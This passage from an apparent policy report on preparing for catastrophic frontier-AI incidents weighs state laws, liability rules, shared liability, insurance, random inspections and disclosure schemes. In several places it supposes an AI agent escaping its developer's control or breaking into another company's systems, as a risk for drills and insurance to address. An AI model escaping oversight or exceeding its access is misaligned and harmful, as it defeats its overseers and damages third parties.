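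All three state laws also let a developer follow a federal standard for reporting incidents instead of the state's own, if the state has approved the federal standard as at least roughly as strict. Illinois also requires equivalent audits, and New York requires copies of the reports. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so the federal government could override parts of it through the terms on which it buys AI.

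At the start of December 2026 the White House accord was still voluntary, so it could not displace state law. It could, however, become enforceable through California's SB 53, which allows the state to approve federal guidance, as well as federal law, as an alternative to its own incident reporting rules. The White House task force's instruction to report incidents might qualify if it became specific and strict enough. A developer that chose to follow the approved guidance instead of California's rules would then break state law if it failed to follow it.

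## Proposals on liability, insurance, inspection and disclosure

A developer can comply with all the new AI laws and still have an emergency plan that would fail. Four proposals would give developers stronger reasons to prepare while largely letting them choose how: making them pay for the harm they cause, having insurers charge careless companies more, sending inspectors, and rewarding people who find and disclose dangers. Other fields have tried versions of all four.

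### Companies that cannot pay for the worst outcome

Developers would have as much reason as society to prevent harm if they had to pay for all the harm they caused, but no company can pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a company treats any liability above its assets as a penalty equal to its assets. It therefore takes too little care to avoid disasters that would cost more than it owns.

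Suppose a company worth $50bn has models that could cause a $500bn loss. The chance of the disaster is 1 per cent a year if the company spends nothing on prevention, and 1/(1 + *x*) per cent if it spends $*x*bn a year. In Shavell's model, the efficient amount of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, where *p* is the probability of the disaster and *L* is the loss. Here that is about $1.24bn a year, which cuts the probability to 0.45 per cent. But the company can lose only $50bn, so it minimises *x* + 50*p*(*x*) instead. The first dollar of prevention would reduce society's expected loss by about $5 but the company's by only 50 cents, so the company spends nothing.

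The result also depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a company pays whenever it causes harm, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. The table applies the same assumptions to companies of different sizes and sets the legal standard of care at the efficient $1.24bn.

| Company's assets | Yearly spending under strict liability | Yearly spending under negligence |
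|---|---|---|
| $50bn | Nothing | Nothing |
| $150bn | $0.22bn | $1.24bn |
| $500bn | $1.24bn | $1.24bn |

The $150bn company does much better under the negligence rule because meeting the standard of care frees it from all liability. For the $50bn company, meeting the standard would still cost more than avoiding liability is worth.

Liability gives a company even less reason to prepare for a disaster than to prevent one. If the $50bn company halved the probability of the disaster, it would save an average of $250m a year. If it instead reduced the loss from $500bn to $350bn by rehearsing its response, it would save nothing, because it would go bankrupt either way. Some economists have found conditions in which companies that cannot pay in full take too much care, but *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this never happens when precautions only reduce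 the size of the harm, as preparedness does.

The leading developers now have more than $50bn. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic could be worth more than $1 trillion when it goes public. But a company's market value would probably collapse after a catastrophe, so its cash is a better guide to what victims could collect. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's cash at $131bn and its computing commitments at roughly $800bn. The cash would roughly cover the $125bn of damage from Hurricane Katrina, but less than 1 per cent of the $16 trillion that COVID-19 is estimated to have cost the United States.

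Shavell discusses several remedies, including minimum asset requirements, compulsory insurance, criminal penalties and direct safety regulation. Each has drawbacks. For example, a $500bn asset minimum would exclude companies that could easily pay for the average yearly harm they cause, though not for the worst case. He suggests a combination would work best.

### Making competitors share the bill

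*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one developer cannot pay for a catastrophe, the others should pay the rest. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, according to a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Friedman hopes that developers would then watch one another, agree on safety practices and outside audits, and share tools for controlling models.

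The plan would put more money at stake, but the total could still fall far short of the loss. If five companies worth $50bn each faced a $500bn loss, the one responsible would pay its full $50bn and the other four would owe $112.5bn each. All five would go bankrupt, and the victims would receive half of what they were owed. Still, the other four companies could lose $200bn between them because of the fifth's conduct, which gives them a strong reason to ask how it tests its agents.

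A company might take more risks if it expected its competitors to pay for the harm it caused. Friedman's simplest answer is to make competitors pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. He also worries about bankrupting a developer that may be best able to prevent further harm, so he considers having competitors pay sooner, with their payments treated as loans. The formula for competitors' shares is weak because a developer that rehearsed its response would owe as much as an equally large one that did not, unless the formula also counted audits or exercises.

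American nuclear companies already have an arrangement of this kind. Since 1975, every reactor owner has had to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. Contributions were originally capped at $5m per reactor, and the cap is now around $160m, or about $16bn in total. The companies founded INPO, their inspection body, only after Three Mile Island, but the original $5m may have been too small to make them watch one another. The precedent is therefore weak evidence against Friedman's plan, which would put far larger sums at risk.

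The same nuclear law limits the industry's total liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) suggests offering AI companies a similar limit if they obtain a safety certificate. This could persuade companies to volunteer, but it would recreate Shavell's problem, because a company has no financial reason to prevent harm above its liability limit.

### What courts consider reasonable care

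Proposals that rely on liability will have little effect if courts rarely find developers liable. The law on AI agents is unsettled. Anthropic told investors that it is unclear whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Anthropic also warned that the limits on liability in its contracts might not be enforceable.

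Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force in the United States. In a negligence case, a court asks what a reasonable company would have done, and it can use a published standard to help decide. They point to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Following industry practice may not protect a developer from liability. In a well-known 1932 case, a court held a tugboat owner liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boat had no working radio to receive weather warnings. Most tugboats had none, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer that never rehearsed its response to an escaped agent might be negligent even if its competitors had never rehearsed theirs.

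The threat of liability is most useful before an incident, but it is also most uncertain then, because a developer cannot know what a court will consider reasonable. A standard that doesn't mention exercises gives the court little help. Kierans and colleagues think that good documentation protects responsible developers, but records can also count against a company. A memo describing a danger that nobody fixed, for example, would help the victims' lawyers.

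### How insurance could reward preparation

An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to check how well its customer has prepared. The nuclear industry's insurer, for instance, considers plants' grades from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) when it sets premiums.

In the earlier drill example, a company has a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $2bn incident, and drills would reduce the harm to $1.4bn. If the company were liable for all the harm and fully insured, a fair premium would be $20m a year without the drills and $14m with them. The $6m saving would cover the $5m cost of the drills. But if the policy covered only the first $300m, the insurer would pay $300m after an incident with or without the drills, so it would have no reason to offer a discount.

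Insurers must also be able to see how a company prepares. In Shavell's model, compulsory insurance leads to the right amount of care if insurers can observe that care. If they cannot, a fully insured company takes no care at all, because the insurer pays for any accident and the premium is the same however careful the company is. Shavell's example of care that is hard to observe is how well an electricity company trains its nuclear plant operators. An insurer could check that an AI company had held a drill, but would find it harder to check whether the drill was difficult or the managers took it seriously.

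Companies that cannot pay for the worst outcome also have little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily. If the $50bn company insured itself against the whole $500bn loss, nine-tenths of a fair premium would cover losses it would not otherwise have to pay.

### Flood insurance with and without a requirement

The history of flood insurance in the United States gives a rough measure of how much a requirement increases uptake. The federal government began offering flood insurance in 1968, often at subsidised prices, but by 1972 there were only about 95,000 policies. In 1973 Congress required lenders to insist on flood cover for most mortgages in high-risk areas, and by 1977 there were about 1.2 million policies. Other events also contributed to the increase. Hurricane Agnes had caused severe floods in 1972, and many more towns joined the scheme after 1973, which allowed their residents to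 buy policies.

A later comparison avoids some of those problems. In 2006, Lloyd Dixon and colleagues at RAND estimated that, in high-risk areas, 75 to 80 per cent of single-family homes subject to the requirement had flood insurance, compared with about 20 per cent of those not subject to it. Owners without a mortgage may have more savings to fall back on, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

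Enforcement still mattered, because about a fifth of the owners required to buy insurance had none. Erwann Michel-Kerjan and colleagues also found in 2012 that households that bought a policy typically kept it for only two to four years.

Buying insurance does not make a house safer, so the scheme has also tried to reward preparation. Since 1990 residents have received discounts of up to 45 per cent if their local government does more than the minimum, for example by keeping buildings off low ground. Only about 1,500 of some 22,000 participating communities have qualified, but they hold most of the policies, which suggests that a discount works best where many people stand to gain.

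### The AI insurance market in 2026

AI developers could not buy enough insurance for such incentives to work, even if a law required them to. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had only about $300m of cover for AI risks and was considering paying larger claims with investors' money. A year later, Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reported that Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offered a policy for AI errors with a $50m limit. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, said the largest developers were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sold that much.

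Insurers have good reasons to be cautious about covering AI risks. They have little history from which to estimate the risk, and their business depends on customers not all claiming at once. A fault in one popular model could harm thousands of companies on the same day. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400m loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims from one developer's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

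Many insurers are therefore removing AI from ordinary business policies. Standard wording that excludes injury and damage arising from generative AI became available in January 2026, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The filings don't show how many policies contain an exclusion. Specialist AI policies can be narrow too. Some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and might not pay if an agent broke into another company's systems.

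Even small insurance policies may do some good. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often test a model in simulations before covering it, which amounts to an informal audit. But those tests estimate how often the model makes mistakes, so a developer could pass them without any plan for a model's escape.

Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports. Some industry officials want the government to cover the largest losses. Terrorism insurance is a precedent. Many insurers stopped offering it after September 2001, and in 2002 Congress required them to offer it again and agreed to share very large losses. The government charges nothing in advance for this promise, so the promise itself gives customers no financial reason to be careful.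 A similar scheme for AI could make support conditional on regular exercises.

### What random inspections achieved

The best evidence for any of the four proposals comes from workplace inspections in California. The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident, and injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not anyone inspects. But between 1996 and 2006, the state's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect.

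*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones the agency had not chosen. It counted injuries from insurance claims because inspectors often make companies keep better accident logs, which can make injuries appear to have increased.

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine's 2012 testimony to Congress, reported that inspections cut injuries by 9.4 per cent and their cost by 26 per cent, with evidence that the effect lasted at least five years. The study found no sign that inspected companies lost sales or jobs, and 4.4 per cent of them had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others. Levine estimated, using many assumptions, that each inspection avoided about $230,000 in medical costs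 and lost earnings.

The study was not quite a randomised trial, because the researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn companies to inspect and had to choose comparison companies by industry, region and size. The US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review of the study, therefore rates its evidence of cause and effect as moderate. That evidence is still much stronger than most evidence on preparedness, because the inspected and comparison companies had similar injury records before the inspections.

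Levine also warned of self-selection in a voluntary federal safety scheme. A company needs a below-average injury rate to join and stay in, so the members would look safe even if the scheme did nothing.

The inspection result may not carry over to rare disasters. Companies in the study had an average of 34 employees, and the injuries were common enough to count. If six AI developers each had a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe every year, there would be one about every 17 years on average. Reducing that risk by 9.4 per cent would lengthen the interval to about 18 years, a change nobody could detect.

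Common injuries and rare disasters can also have different causes. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had wrongly taken a falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Handrails and safety boots prevent falls but don't stop a fuel tank from being overfilled. An inspector who judged an AI company's safety by counting minor software faults could make the same mistake.

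Inspectors would learn more by checking whether emergency arrangements work. They could arrive unannounced, trigger a false alarm and time how long staff took to pause a training run. Staff at OpenAI took five and a half hours to pause one in July 2026. There are so few frontier developers that the government could inspect them all and choose only the dates at random, so that nobody could prepare for a particular day.

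### What experts expect from disclosure

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND Delphi study in which participants favoured gentler measures. In January and February 2025, 24 American experts in AI technology and policy assessed 11 kinds of measure over three online rounds. In a Delphi study, participants see a summary of the group's answers after each round and can revise their own.

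The experts rated incentives to find and disclose risks, together with voluntary safety standards, as the most promising of the 11 proposals. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may do certain things as the least promising. But they were not very hopeful about any of the proposals, and by the end they had become more doubtful that most were feasible.

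The experts judged whether each measure was both desirable and feasible, so their ranking does not show that voluntary measures would reduce risk more than mandatory ones. They were also unsure about most measures on both criteria. They thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years, which makes anything that needs a federal law look much less feasible. RAND advises decision-makers to concentrate on promising measures that can go ahead without a federal law. The experts answered before the agent incidents and before Illinois made yearly audits compulsory, so some might answer differently today.

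Two other surveys used different questions and got different results. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62 and 87 per cent of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would be effective. For reporting incidents and sharing security information, the range was 70 to 91 per cent. Ninety-eight per cent considered each measure technically feasible, but that does not make it politically feasible. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts published in June 2026, concluded that voluntary action by developers needs to be backed by rules and enforcement. All three surveys collected opinions, which are weaker evidence than the California inspections.

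Romanosky and colleagues suggest well-designed disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from lawsuits if they look for flaws in good faith. Both would help with detection and address the fear of legal action that discourages outsiders from testing models, but neither would make a company practise responding to what outsiders find.

American aviation offers a model for encouraging people to disclose problems. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation that did not lead to an accident. The system has received more than two million reports. Its effect on crashes is hard to isolate, because aircraft and training improved over the same period, but the number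 of reports shows that people will disclose mistakes when doing so protects them. California's AI law offers developers no such protection. The state receives their incident reports and can also sue them, so a developer unsure whether an incident meets the legal definition has a reason to stay silent.
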